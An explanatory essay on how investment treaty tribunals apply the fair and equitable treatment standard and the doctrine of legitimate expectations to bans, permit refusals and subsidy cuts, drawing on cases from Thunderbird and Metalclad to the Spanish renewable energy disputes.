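# Legitimate expectations and fair and equitable treatment in claims against regulatory halts

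## Background: investment treaties and the promise of fair treatment

In 2015 Norway banned the harvesting of snow crab in its part of the Loop Hole, an area of the Barents Sea where it had not previously restricted the catch. SIA North Star, a Latvian fishing company, lost access to the crabs after Norwegian authorities twice arrested and fined its vessel. In 2020 the company and its owner brought a claim against Norway under a treaty between Norway and Latvia that promises fair treatment to investors. The arbitrators found no breach because Norway had never assured the company that the fishery would stay open (Poon, Koh and colleagues, *Fair and Equitable Treatment*, 2024).

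Disputes like this one fall under international investment law, which protects people and companies that invest in foreign countries. Most of its rules are in investment treaties, in which states promise certain treatment to each other's investors. These treaties usually let an investor bring a claim directly against the host state, the country where it invested. States had concluded 3,369 investment agreements by the end of 2025, of which 2,661 were in force, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. About 85% of those in force date from 2010 or earlier, when drafters tended to write short, open-ended promises.

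### Who may claim, who decides and what a winner gets

The claimant has to be foreign. A domestic company that loses its permit under the same measure can normally sue only in the national courts. However, a foreign holding company can meet the requirement. A Maltese company that indirectly owned a Bulgarian solar plant claimed against Bulgaria, and two Singaporean holding companies claimed against Peru over power plants that their Peruvian subsidiaries ran.

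Each claim is decided by a tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, whom the parties normally choose for that one dispute. Earlier awards do not bind the tribunal. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor State Dispute Settlement mechanisms* (2026), which opposes the whole system, objects that the system has no permanent bench and no binding appeal. A losing party can ask for an award to be annulled or set aside, but only on narrow grounds. Many cases run at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. ICSID had registered 1,085 cases by the end of 2025, including some based on contracts with a state. Across all forums there were 1,463 known treaty cases, and UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) warns that the true number is probably higher because the parties can keep some arbitrations confidential.

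Tribunals usually award compensation to investors who win, and investors can enforce these awards in most of the world, as Ferguson (2020) notes in *The Limits of the Comparative Public Law Methodology in International Investment Law*. Tribunals rarely order a state to reissue a permit or repeal a law, so a government that loses can keep its ban but must compensate the investor.

According to UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025), investors sought $100 million or more in about 60% of cases, and more than $1 billion in 143 of them. Eighteen known awards exceed $1 billion. Investors won money in 29% of concluded cases, while states won 38% and the parties settled 17%. But a government facing a billion-dollar claim may hesitate to regulate even before a tribunal rules. Riffel (2025), in *International Investment Law, Rule of Law, and Democracy*, cites the delayed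 introduction of plain tobacco packaging as probably the best-known example.

### Two forms of the promise

Most claims about broken expectations rely on the promise of fair and equitable treatment (FET). When free-standing, this promise is often only half a sentence long. The 2007 treaty between Czechia and Bahrain, for instance, provides that investments "shall at all times be accorded fair and equitable treatment" and leaves arbitrators to decide what that requires.

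The other main form ties FET to the minimum standard of treatment, the lowest treatment that customary international law allows a state to give foreigners. Customary international law is the law that grows out of states' general practice. Under such a clause, FET gives the investor nothing beyond that minimum.

*The cost of inaction* (Dumberry, 2023) examines 279 public awards that interpret FET clauses. Free-standing clauses make up almost 80% of the FET provisions that states agreed to between 1959 and 2023, and clauses tied to the minimum standard make up less than 10%. About another 10% mention "international law" without naming the minimum standard. Tribunals treated that mention as a reference to the minimum standard in only 15 of 63 awards, so it protects states less than it might appear to.

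Investors succeed more often under free-standing clauses. Tribunals found a breach in about half of the 120 awards on ordinary free-standing clauses, and in 32 of 54 under the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral energy agreement that also has a free-standing clause. They found a breach in only 6 of 27 awards under NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement. The NAFTA states had issued a joint note in 2001 tying their clause to the minimum standard.

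Part of the gap may come from the particular states and disputes under NAFTA rather than the wording. In the small group of awards under other treaties with wording similar to NAFTA's, tribunals found breaches about as often as under free-standing clauses. The date of an award also matters. Among more than 20 recent awards that defined expectations narrowly under free-standing clauses, Dumberry counted breaches in only about 30%.

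### What tribunals read into it

Tribunals have drawn four main duties from the phrase "fair and equitable treatment": not to act arbitrarily, to give due process, to be transparent, and to respect the investor's legitimate expectations.

Arbitrariness is hard to prove. The snow crab tribunal adopted a phrase from a 1989 judgment of the International Court of Justice, "a wilful disregard of due process of law", and found none in Norway's conduct. Norway had taken scientific and legal advice before it classed the crab as a seabed species under its own control. The due process standard can be lenient. In *Orazul v. Argentina*, a dispute over electricity rules, officials had left some of the company's petitions unanswered and had acted without hearing it, yet the majority found no breach, because the company could still go to the Argentine courts. Transparency mostly concerns whether an investor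 could find out which rules applied to it. It is the most disputed of the four. Only one NAFTA tribunal treated it as a separate duty, and a court later set that award aside.

Claims against regulatory halts mostly depend on the investor's expectations. The tribunal in *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), a leading case about a bank, called them "the dominant element" of fair and equitable treatment (FET). But where a treaty ties FET to the minimum standard, most tribunals treat a broken expectation as one factor in deciding whether the state acted arbitrarily or denied due process, not as a breach in itself.

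### Four questions about an expectation

A legitimate expectation is a legally protected expectation that the state's conduct created and the investor reasonably relied on. Tribunals word the test in different ways. The award in *Antaris v. Czech Republic* (2018), quoted in Aceris Law's *Legitimate Expectations in Investment Arbitration* (2018), required a representation by the state, reasonable reliance on it and its later repudiation. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union follows much the same sequence. The test can be reduced to four questions.

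1. Did the state's conduct create the expectation? A hope that the investor formed on its own does not count. North Star had emails from Norwegian authorities, but they concerned Norwegian vessels and the landing of crabs in Norway, and did not suggest that harvesting would remain unrestricted.

2. Was it reasonable? The tribunal in the Bulgarian solar case asked both whether this investor had actually held the expectation and whether a normal investor would have held it in the circumstances. Fishers had taken snow crab from the Barents Sea in significant quantities only since 2013, so the lack of rules was a poor basis for expecting that none would come.

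3. Did the investor rely on it when investing? Dates often settle this. North Star invoked the actions of the mayor of Båtsfjord, where it processed its catch, and of visiting politicians, but all of that happened after it had invested.

4. Did the state defeat it? A ban on an activity obviously defeats an expectation that the activity may continue. Whether that is enough is less obvious. Riffel describes the law as unsettled on whether defeating a legitimate expectation breaches FET by itself, or only if the state also acted arbitrarily.

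The investor needs a yes to all four.

### How FET differs from expropriation

An investor whose project is stopped will often plead indirect expropriation as well. In an indirect expropriation, the state's measure has the effect of a taking even though the owner keeps the title, whereas in a direct one the state takes the property. For an indirect expropriation, tribunals generally require that the investment lose all or nearly all of its value, or that the owner lose control of it.

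FET has no such threshold. A tribunal can find a breach even if the business still runs but earns less, and the size of the loss then affects the compensation. An investor whose mine is permanently closed by a government might meet both tests, but an investor whose solar plant still sells power at a lower price will rarely meet the test for expropriation and so relies on FET. The two claims overlap because, under some treaties, tribunals also consider the investor's reasonable expectations when deciding whether a measure is indirect expropriation.

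### Where the doctrine came from

The idea of legitimate expectations comes from administrative law, the national law that governs how public authorities use their powers. Courts in many countries accept that an authority that has led someone to expect something cannot simply disregard that expectation, but they differ on the consequences. Ferguson explains that in Australian law, an expectation helps to determine what a fair hearing requires, and a decision made without a fair hearing can be invalid. The person then gets a proper decision, which may still be a refusal. Investment tribunals went further and gave investors a right to have the expectation fulfilled or be compensated.

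They began to do so in the early 2000s, according to *A Fundamental Shift in Power*, a UCLA Law Review article. The early sources usually cited are *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) and the arbitrator Thomas Wälde's separate opinion in *Thunderbird v. Mexico* (2005). Some governments resisted, including the United States, which argued that the treaties offered no basis for the doctrine.

Those who defend borrowing the idea of legitimate expectations from national public law think the comparison makes awards more consistent and legitimate. Riffel replies that tribunals adopted the idea without its limits. National courts weigh an expectation against the public interest, and German and EU law give little protection against future changes in legislation beyond, at most, transitional arrangements. The objection is strong for regulatory halts because so many of them are imposed by legislation. It is probably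 weaker than it was fifteen years ago, because many recent tribunals have defined expectations narrowly.

### *Bolivia v. Chile*

The International Court of Justice considered the doctrine in 2018, in a case that did not involve investors. Bolivia, landlocked since it lost its coast to Chile in the nineteenth century, asked the Court to declare that Chile had to negotiate over sovereign access to the Pacific. Bolivia argued, among other things, that Chile's many statements over the years had created a legitimate expectation, and it pointed out that investment tribunals applied the principle widely.

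The Court rejected this argument in one paragraph of *Obligation to negotiate access* (2018), observing that those tribunals were applying treaty clauses on fair and equitable treatment and that their awards did not establish any such principle in general international law. Judge ad hoc Daudet agreed on this point in his dissent (International Court of Justice, 2018). Bolivia also failed on estoppel, an older doctrine that can hold a state to a clear representation on which another state has relied to its detriment. Chile had repeatedly said it was willing to negotiate, but that did not oblige it to do so, and Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its position in reliance on Chile's words.

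The judgment leaves claims under FET clauses intact. IAReporter's *International Court of Justice finds no principle of legitimate expectations* adds that the Court did not address whether the customary minimum standard might itself protect foreign investors' expectations. Still, the doctrine now has a narrower legal basis than its wide use suggests. Without a treaty, an investor cannot rely on a general rule about expectations. Even under a treaty, the investor has to persuade the tribunal that the clause covers expectations, and earlier awards are only persuasive authority. In 2007, a committee reviewing the award in *MTD v. Chile* similarly held that expectations do not create obligations different from those in the treaty.

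States can therefore also avoid the open promise of FET by wording their treaties differently. About half of the investment-protection agreements signed since 2021 either omit FET or replace it with a closed list of duties. But the old treaties remain, and investors based the vast majority of their 2025 claims on treaties from before 2010.

### Kinds of regulatory halt

A regulatory halt is a state measure that temporarily or permanently stops a lawful project or activity. Four kinds recur in the cases, and they pose different difficulties for an investor's claim.

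A ban ends an activity for everyone, or for a whole class of operators, as Norway's did. Governments usually impose bans through general rules, so an investor has trouble showing that the state made a promise to that investor in particular.

A moratorium is a halt that the government describes as temporary. The investor keeps its property and perhaps its permit, but its costs mount and its financing may lapse. Early on, nobody knows whether the activity will resume, so it is hard to determine the loss or the date on which the treatment became unfair.

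The refusal or withdrawal of a permit affects a single project and tends to leave a file of applications, letters and conditions in which the investor can look for an assurance. Withdrawal takes back something the state had already granted, whereas a first-time applicant had only the prospect of a permit. Non-renewal is somewhere between the two. In *Tecmed*, for example, Mexico had refused to renew the operating permit of a Spanish-owned landfill.

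Removing a subsidy leaves the activity lawful, so it amounts to a halt only if the project cannot survive without the support. Many cuts fall short of that. Subsidy cuts have still led to a great deal of litigation, including claims against Spain and Italy after they reduced support for renewable energy. In these disputes, the supposed promise is often found in a statute that was open to every producer rather than in a letter to the investor.

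## Assurances and permits: which state acts create an expectation

Whether a state created an expectation depends mainly on what its officials said or signed, and to whom. In *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008), the investor relied on several kinds of assurance, and the tribunal ranked them.

Continental, an American insurer, owned an Argentine insurance company that held bank deposits, treasury bills and government bonds. In the crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina froze deposits, ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar, converted dollar deposits and debts into pesos, and defaulted on its bonds. Continental could point to several promises that none of this would happen. The economy minister had said publicly that the exchange rate would hold. A law of September 2001 declared bank deposits untouchable. The written terms of the government securities included payment in dollars.

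The tribunal gave political statements "the least legal value, regrettably but notoriously so". It gave general laws only somewhat more weight, because legislatures often amend and repeal them and a major international investor in a risky country should know that. It ranked contractual undertakings highest, since they create legal rights and therefore an expectation that the state will perform. It also considered the state's good faith, the public interest behind the measure and any steps to soften its effects.

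Continental lost on the minister's statements. The deposit law did not help it much either, because Argentina passed the law to prop up confidence when the crisis was already obvious, after Continental had entered the country. Against any expectation that remained, Argentina could invoke a treaty clause that excuses necessary emergency measures.

Only the claim over treasury bills succeeded. In December 2004, as the emergency faded, Argentina offered to swap the bills for new securities worth, by Continental's account, 30 cents on the dollar, and required holders who accepted to waive all their other rights. The tribunal found this unfair and awarded $2.8 million plus interest out of the $112 million Continental had sought, as Vis-Dunbar (2008) reported in *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic*.

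The result fits the ranking only loosely. A contract is the best basis for an expectation, but it does not guarantee compensation. Continental also had contractual rights under other government securities, and lost on those because Argentina had changed their terms during the crisis.

### Five kinds of state act

The Continental tribunal left permits and letters to individual investors out of its ranking. Adding them from other cases gives five kinds of state act. No tribunal has adopted the whole list, and an exact permit may well count for more than a vague letter. The order depends mostly on how precisely the act fixes what the state will do, whether whoever issued it had authority over the matter, and whether it addressed this investor or everyone.

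1. A contract with the investor, especially one with a stabilization clause. Such a clause promises that later changes in law will not apply to the investor, or that the state will compensate for them. The state has agreed to exact words with a named party, and normally through a body empowered to sign. Most tribunals seem to protect only expectations that rest on a commitment addressed directly or indirectly to the investor, according to Farnelli (2021), in *Recent Trends in Investment Arbitration Concerning Legitimate Expectations*, and those commitments usually take the form of stabilization clauses.

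2. A written assurance to a named investor. It can be as precise as a contract, but officials often write such letters without a set procedure and on the basis of whatever the investor has told them.

3. A permit. A competent authority issues it to a named holder under a statute, so neither authority nor addressee is usually in doubt. It ranks below a good letter because of its content: it allows an activity and rarely deals with what the law will be in ten years.

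4. A general statute. It may be very precise, and no domestic body has more authority than the legislature, but it addresses everyone and the legislature can change it. Statutes that promise subsidies for a fixed number of years are the main source of dispute here.

5. A political statement. Speeches, strategies and brochures are general promotion. They seldom specify what the state will do, and a minister on a podium usually has no power to bind the legislature or another agency.

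A state's mere tolerance of an activity does very little to create an expectation. In the snow crab case, crews of Norwegian government ships had accepted North Star's port control forms without asking where the crabs came from. Poon and colleagues report that the tribunal did not consider this an assurance, partly because fishers took most of the crabs from Russian waters at the time and the Norwegian authorities could not easily have checked their origin.

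### The gaming operator's letter

The investor in *Thunderbird v. Mexico* had a letter from the regulator, which ought to be strong evidence of a legitimate expectation. Thunderbird, a Canadian company that ran gaming halls, wanted to open several in Mexico, where gambling was illegal. It knew that the authorities had been trying to shut down a Mexican operator of similar machines. In August 2000 EDM, the Mexican company it worked through, asked the interior ministry for an opinion on its "video game machines for games of skills and ability".

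ICSID's *Thunderbird v. Mexico* contains the request and the reply in full. EDM wrote that the games involved no chance or betting, and that players aligned symbols on a screen by skill to win tickets, which they could trade for goods or services. EDM already had machines in one town and hoped to place about 2,000 more nationwide. The ministry replied twelve days after the date of the request that it could not prohibit the machines if they operated "in the form and conditions stated by you". It also restated the ban on gambling, mentioned that slot machines could fall under it, and warned EDM that luck must play no part in its machines.

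Thunderbird opened halls in three cities. A new government took office in December 2000, and in February 2001 the ministry closed the hall in Nuevo Laredo. It lifted the seals about three weeks later because of irregularities in the closure order. In July the ministry held a hearing at which Thunderbird presented witnesses and a demonstration machine. In October the ministry ruled in a 31-page decision that the machines were illegal gambling equipment, and ordered the halls in Matamoros and Nuevo Laredo to close. It closed the third hall, in Reynosa, in January 2002.

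The tribunal started with EDM's request, because the ministry had answered only the question EDM had asked. The machines contained random number generators, and the operator's manual for one model allowed payouts anywhere between 50% and 95%. Players fed in dollar bills and could redeem winning tickets for cash. EDM had disclosed none of this in its request, which included no manuals or photographs and gave model numbers that described the size of the monitors. Thunderbird's own Mexican lawyer testified that he would most likely have revised his favorable opinion had he known about the cash.

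Thunderbird argued that the ministry knew such machines from its dispute with the Mexican operator and could have asked for more information or inspected them. The tribunal found no evidence that officials knew how EDM's machines worked, and thought that a company asking for an official opinion should supply the facts. It did not accept that the ministry had approved the business by leaving it alone for six months, which was a reasonable time to begin enforcement. It added that whichever standard it applied, "the broadest or the narrowest", the letter had created no legitimate expectation.

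The tribunal also doubted that Thunderbird had relied on the letter. Before the ministry replied, EDM had leased premises, imported 80 machines and, by its own account, opened its first hall.

Thunderbird had agreed to pay two Mexican lawyers a "success fee" of $300,000 for obtaining the letter, and a draft letter offered another $700,000 if no competitor received a letter like Thunderbird's. The fee arrangement played no part in the decision. Neither the lawyers nor the officials of the time testified, so the tribunal declined to speculate and read the documents at face value.

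In January 2006 the tribunal dismissed the claim and ordered Thunderbird to pay Mexico about $1.25 million in costs, although tribunals at the time often did not make losing investors pay the state's legal costs. A US federal court then refused to set the award aside, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *International Thunderbird Gaming Corporation v. United Mexican States* (2007).

Thomas Wälde, one of the three arbitrators, disagreed in a *Separate Opinion*, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. He accepted much the same test as his colleagues, but added that the officials must have been legally competent and have followed the proper procedure. He thought the state should bear the risk of ambiguity in its assurances, particularly when the investor is small and inexperienced. He read the ministry's letter as Thunderbird would reasonably have understood it, and thought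 the months of tolerance had confirmed that understanding. Even so, he would have awarded less than 0.5% of the sum claimed.

Wälde's rule makes sense when officials choose vague words, but it fits these facts less well because most of the uncertainty came from what EDM had left out. The ministry had also attached an express condition to its answer. A letter of this kind gives an investor an assurance about the activity the investor described, but probably none about a different activity.

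### What a permit holder may expect

A permit allows a particular activity, usually at a particular place and for a set term. During that term the holder can reasonably expect the authority to apply the permit as written and to withdraw it only on grounds the law provides. The permit does not by itself guarantee renewal, it does not exempt the holder from later law, and it rarely creates an expectation that the law will stay as it is. On Farnelli's reading of the cases, unless the state has created such an expectation, a general measure that it adopts in good faith and without discrimination does not in itself breach FET.

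*Tecmed v. Mexico* is the leading case in which an investor received more protection than the text of its permit offered. Tecmed, a Spanish company, bought a hazardous waste landfill near Hermosillo in 1996. Its operating permit had to be renewed every year. In November 1998, after local protests, the federal environmental agency refused to renew the permit and ordered the landfill to close. According to *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2018), a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the agency argued in part that the company had agreed to move the landfill farther from the city and had not done so.

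In a pleading published on italaw, Mexico argued that Tecmed had no legitimate expectation of operating the site in the long term. The wording of the permit seems to support this, but the tribunal looked at the whole relationship. A landfill takes years to earn back its cost, and the authorities knew that when the company bought it. Tecmed had agreed to relocate on the understanding that it could keep operating until a new site was ready, but none was ready when the agency refused to renew the permit. The agency also cited breaches of the permit, though it had earlier treated such breaches as minor. The tribunal concluded that the agency had used the renewal decision to end a political problem. It found both an expropriation and a breach of FET and awarded about $5.5 million, roughly a tenth of the claim.

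Those facts support a narrow rule. An authority that may refuse renewal must do so for reasons connected with the permit, and must respect any arrangement it has made with the holder in the meantime. But the tribunal in *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003) set out a far broader rule. It held that a foreign investor expects the state to act consistently, "free from ambiguity and totally transparently", so that the investor can know in advance all the rules that will govern its investment, and the policies and administrative practices behind them.

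Few governments could meet that standard for long, because agencies disagree, policies change and officials write unclear letters. Later tribunals nonetheless quoted the passage often, including the one that decided *MTD v. Chile* in 2004. The committee that reviewed the *MTD* award traced the state's obligations to the treaty alone and called the *Tecmed* tribunal's reliance on expectations "questionable". It warned that a tribunal that used expectations to create new rights might exceed its powers, but it left the award in force because it thought the *MTD* tribunal had in substance applied the treaty.

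The criticism matters most for permits. Under the broad version of *Tecmed*, a permit holder could claim to have expected stable rules for the whole life of its project, whatever the permit's terms. If the treaty is the source of the duty, the holder has to show that the state treated it unfairly, and the permit is evidence of what both sides understood.

### When authorities disagree

A large project normally needs approval from several authorities, and one of them may refuse what another has encouraged. Under international law, the state is responsible for the acts of all of them. Mexico accepted this in *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), so it could not defend itself by blaming a municipality.

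Metalclad, an American waste company, bought the Mexican firm COTERIN in September 1993 to build a hazardous waste landfill in Guadalcázar, in the state of San Luis Potosí. COTERIN had federal permits to build and operate the landfill and a land-use permit from the state. According to the award published by ICSID, Metalclad asked before the purchase whether it also needed municipal permits, and federal officials assured it that it had everything it needed.

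Construction of the landfill began in May 1994. In October the municipality ordered it to stop because Metalclad had no municipal construction permit. By Metalclad's account, federal officials advised it to apply for one to keep relations friendly and told it that the municipality had no basis for refusing. Metalclad applied, resumed building and finished the landfill in March 1995, but demonstrators blocked the opening. In November the federal environmental authorities signed an agreement that allowed the landfill to operate. Ten days later, thirteen months after Metalclad had applied, the municipality refused the permit at a meeting it had not told Metalclad about. Federal officials nevertheless approved a tenfold increase in capacity, to 360,000 tons a year, in February 1996. In 1997 the outgoing state governor decreed the area a reserve for rare cacti, and the landfill never opened.

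The tribunal held that Metalclad was entitled to rely on the federal officials. The experts disagreed about whether Mexican law required a municipal permit. The tribunal reasoned that even if it did, the federal government had authority over hazardous waste, and the municipality could consider only the physical construction. The municipality had instead cited local opposition and ecological concerns, among other things. The tribunal added that once a central government learns of possible confusion about the legal requirements, it must promptly determine and clearly state the correct position.

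The tribunal was generous to Metalclad. The municipality had refused COTERIN a similar permit in both 1991 and 1992, according to IISD's *Metalclad v. Mexico*, so a careful buyer had reason to expect trouble. The state had also specified in its land-use permit that the permit did not authorize construction or the operation of a business, yet the tribunal took it to imply political support for the project.

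The tribunal based its $16.7 million award on what Metalclad had spent, because the landfill had never operated and had no record of profits. The company's president called this a token amount, according to CorpWatch's *Country Ordered to Pay US Company $17 Million for NAFTA Violations*. Mexico challenged the award in a Canadian court, which set aside the finding on fair treatment because the tribunal had relied on a duty of transparency that NAFTA's investment chapter did not contain. But the court upheld the finding that the cactus decree was an expropriation, so most of the money was still due. The Bureau of National Affairs reported that Mexico paid just over $16 million.

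*Metalclad* is therefore weaker authority on official assurances than its fame suggests, but lawyers still rely on this line of cases. In a September 2026 client note, *Data Centers in Dispute*, the law firm WilmerHale cites earlier awards against states whose local governments refused permits that other authorities had led the investor to expect, and warns that similar disputes are arising over data centers.

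In *MTD v. Chile* the conflict was within the national government. MTD, a Malaysian developer, planned a new town on farmland at Pirque, south of Santiago. Chile's Foreign Investment Commission approved the investment and signed contracts with MTD that named the site. But the zoning plan reserved the land for agriculture, and the housing ministry refused to rezone it.

Chile argued that the commission had approved only the import of capital and that the contracts made MTD responsible for obtaining every other permit. The tribunal agreed that MTD had no right to a zoning change and that Chile had no duty to inform investors about its planning law. But it held that a government could not fairly approve a project for a specific place where its own settled policy prohibited the project. Chile breached the treaty because two arms of its government acted inconsistently toward the same investor.

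MTD still recovered only about $5.9 million, half of its net loss. It had paid a price for the land that assumed development, without making payment conditional on the rezoning or getting proper advice on whether rezoning was likely. The tribunal treated these as business mistakes that MTD would have made regardless of how Chile behaved.

The approach in *MTD* seems a better way to handle conflicting assurances than the one in *Metalclad*. In *Metalclad*, the tribunal had to decide whether or not the company could rely on what officials told it, and the municipality's earlier refusals then did not affect the sum awarded. In *MTD*, the tribunal held the state liable for its inconsistency but reduced the damages because the investor had not checked. Under this approach, an official's assurance about a matter that another authority controls may be enough to establish a breach, but an investor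 that never asks the other authority risks receiving less than full compensation.

### Permit holders and applicants

A permit applicant can expect the authority to apply the criteria in the law and to give the applicant a chance to meet them, but normally cannot expect a favorable decision.

Many investors are permit holders and applicants at once. Metalclad held federal permits but was an applicant before the municipality, and much of its successful argument concerned the municipality's long delay, its meeting without notice and its reliance on reasons outside its powers. Tecmed held a permit until it expired and had applied for the next one. Thunderbird was neither a holder nor an applicant, and it never claimed that the ministry's letter was a license. The tribunal also rejected its expropriation claim, because no compensation is due for a ban on a business in which the investor never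 had a vested right. The distinction between holders and applicants comes up again with the German offshore wind developers, some of whom were still waiting for permits when the law changed.

In *Bilcon v. Canada* (2015), investors whose application had been rejected won their claim. The Clayton family, the American owners of Bilcon, wanted to open a quarry and marine terminal at Whites Point in Nova Scotia. Provincial officials and publications had encouraged mining investment, and officials had encouraged this project in particular. The federal and provincial governments then referred it to a joint environmental review panel. In 2007 the panel recommended rejection, chiefly because the quarry would conflict with the "core values" of the local community, and both governments followed the recommendation.

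A majority of the tribunal found a breach even of NAFTA's minimum standard of treatment, without holding that the encouragement amounted to a promise of approval. The encouragement had led the Claytons to expect that the authorities would assess the quarry under the ordinary environmental rules, and they had spent years and large sums on that assessment. The panel had instead rested its decision on a criterion that, in the majority's view, had no basis in the legislation and that nobody had announced in advance. It had also failed to analyse which harmful effects would remain after mitigation, which Canadian law required it to do.

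The third arbitrator, Donald McRae, dissented. He thought the panel could properly consider effects on the community, and that if it had misapplied Canadian law, the remedy lay in the Canadian courts. He warned that the majority had turned a possible breach of domestic law into a breach of the treaty, and that review panels would hesitate to give weight to local opinion.

His objection has some force. The general encouragement in *Bilcon* was the kind of act that the *Continental* tribunal ranked lowest, and it might have counted for little without the officials' direct dealings with the family and the defects in the review. The investors sought more than $440 million, largely for the profits of a quarry that would have run for decades, but in 2019 the tribunal awarded them $7 million plus interest. They had not proved that a proper review would have ended in approval, so they could recover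 only the value of the lost chance to have a proper review.

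## Subsidies: when a general law counts as a promise

Most investors in Spanish solar and wind plants relied on a general decree that set the price of their electricity for decades. Spain repealed it after six years. Investors have brought more than 50 claims over the repeal and related cuts, so tribunals have repeatedly had to decide, on nearly identical facts, when a general law counts as a promise to the people who act on it.

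### How the Spanish scheme worked

A 1997 electricity law entitled renewable energy producers to a "reasonable rate of return" but gave no figure. The government set the details by decree. Royal Decree 661/2007, which is at the center of the disputes, let a producer choose between a fixed tariff for all its electricity and the market price plus a premium (Biggs 2021, *The Scope of Investors’ Legitimate Expectations under the FET Standard*). The tariff was above the market price, rose with inflation and, for solar plants, ran for 25 years. To qualify, a plant had to be listed in a state register.

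The decree also provided for a tariff review in 2010, but under Article 44(3) the revisions "shall not affect facilities" commissioned by a cut-off date. In its press release, the government called this a guarantee that gave producers "legal safety".

Investors responded much faster than the government had planned. It had aimed for 371 megawatts of photovoltaic capacity by 2010, but Spain had about nine times as much by the end of 2008. Meanwhile, the government kept electricity bills too low to cover the system's regulated costs, which included the subsidies. This gap, known as the tariff deficit, had opened before the solar boom, but the subsidies widened it and the financial crisis made it harder to close. By 2013, the accumulated debt exceeded €25 billion.

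Spain cut back in stages.

- In 2008 it offered lower tariffs to new photovoltaic plants, and stated in the new decree that it might change them later.
- In 2010 it capped the hours of production that earned support and charged producers for access to the grid. It also repeated, for solar thermal plants already on the register, that later tariff revisions would not affect them.
- In 2012 it introduced a 7% tax on income from electricity production.
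- In 2013 it abolished the premium option and then repealed Royal Decree 661/2007 altogether, for existing plants as well as new ones.
- In 2014 it fixed the figures for the replacement scheme.

Under the replacement, a plant sells its power at the market price and may also receive a "special payment". To calculate the payment, the government sorted plants into categories and worked out what an efficient "standard plant" in each category would have cost to build and run. It then paid enough for the standard plant to earn 7.398% a year before tax over its lifetime, which was the average yield on ten-year Spanish government bonds plus three percentage points. An owner whose plant had cost more than the standard one earned less. The government also counted past income, so a plant that had done well under the old tariffs could receive little or nothing from then on.

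### The score so far

*2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026) reports that Spain had lost 27 of 52 claims, although several of those awards were still under challenge. In March 2025, Spain's energy ministry counted 51 claims totalling €10.6 billion (MITECO, *La Comisión Europea rechaza que España abone a Antin la compensación*, 2025). Tribunals had decided 43 of them. Spain had won ten outright and had three awards annulled, and investors had been granted €1.5 billion. The ministry presents this as a success because tribunals had cut the sums claimed by 85%.

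Spain's record of wins and losses is a poor guide to what the decree promised. Some of its wins were unrelated to that question. UNCTAD's *Spain*, a list of the cases against the country, records that the tribunals in *Sapec* and *European Solar Farms* declined jurisdiction in 2024. In *EBL* and *Portigon*, the tribunals found that Spain had committed a breach but awarded no damages.

Collecting the awards against Spain has been slow, partly because the European Commission ruled that paying the investor Antin's award would be illegal state aid. In October 2026 the companies concerned counted 27 unpaid awards worth about €1.75 billion, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal, as Bolsamania reported in *EEUU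 rechaza el recurso de España y despeja el camino* (2026).

### Three readings of one decree

The tribunal in *Charanne v. Spain* (2016), the first of these cases to reach an award, held that Spain had made no specific promise. Charanne and a second company owned shares in a Spanish solar business and challenged only the 2010 cuts. They argued that the tariff decrees applied to a small group, the registered producers, and so amounted to a commitment to each of them. They also cited a government brochure called "The sun can be yours".

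The majority answered that a general rule does not become a specific commitment just because it covers few people. If it did, states could hardly regulate any specialized industry. The majority considered registration an administrative step and the brochure general promotion. But it accepted that investors could expect Spain not to change the rules unreasonably or disproportionately, for instance by suddenly removing the scheme's essential features. It found that the 2010 cuts had not gone that far, and it left the 2013 repeal for others to judge.

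*Eiser v. Spain* (2017) was about the repeal. Eiser, a British infrastructure fund, and its Luxembourg subsidiary had put about €126 million into three solar thermal plants. The tribunal agreed with the *Charanne* majority that without an explicit undertaking no investor could expect the tariffs never to change. But the Energy Charter Treaty requires states to create "stable" conditions for investors and to treat them fairly. The tribunal concluded that Spain owed long-term investors stability in the basic features of the scheme they had relied on. Spain could adjust that scheme, but for plants already built it could not replace it with one based on entirely different principles that ignored the plants' actual costs and debts. The change had destroyed nearly all the value of Eiser's investment, and the tribunal awarded €128 million.

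An ICSID committee annulled that award in 2020 because one arbitrator, Stanimir Alexandrov, had not disclosed his relationship with an expert, as Simson (2025) recounts in *Energy Investors Win €262M In Renewed Fight With Spain*. The expert worked for the Brattle Group, the consultancy that calculated Eiser's losses. The committee did not rule on the tribunal's view of the decree, so we can infer little from the annulment about whether that view was right. Eiser filed its claim again, and in October 2025 a new tribunal awarded it €262 million plus interest. Brattle reports that the tribunal relied entirely on the consultancy's damages analysis. According to Debevoise (2025), Eiser's law firm, the majority held that Spain had gone beyond legitimate regulatory adjustment.

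The tribunal in *RREEF v. Spain* (2018) started from the 1997 law instead. It regarded the tariff decree as one way of carrying out that law, which guaranteed only a reasonable return. Spain could therefore change the tariffs, and even the whole method of payment, as long as the plants still earned that return. Spain lost anyway. The majority objected to how the new scheme counted past income against future payments, and held that Spain had to make up any shortfall below a reasonable return. The tribunal awarded RREEF €59.6 million, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025).

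Tribunals have also combined these views. RWE, a German energy company with stakes in 16 wind farms and four hydroelectric plants, failed to persuade its tribunal that the decree or the registration of its plants was a specific commitment. According to IISD's *Tribunal rules in favour of claimants in another Spanish solar dispute*, the tribunal then asked whether the reform was suitable for reducing the tariff deficit, whether it was necessary, and whether it put an excessive burden on the investor. Spain passed the first two tests but failed the third for some plants, because their returns had fallen well below the level Spain itself had declared reasonable. The tribunal also held that Spain could not make ten plants pay back money they had already received, which the experts put at €14.82 million.

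RWE won about €28 million, and the tribunal capped its damages so that no plant would recover more than a 7.398% return. One arbitrator, Judd Kessler, wrote separately that this was too little. He argued that Spain had made a specific commitment when it offered foreign investors stated rates for a stated number of years, and that the case had nothing to do with limiting Spain's power to regulate.

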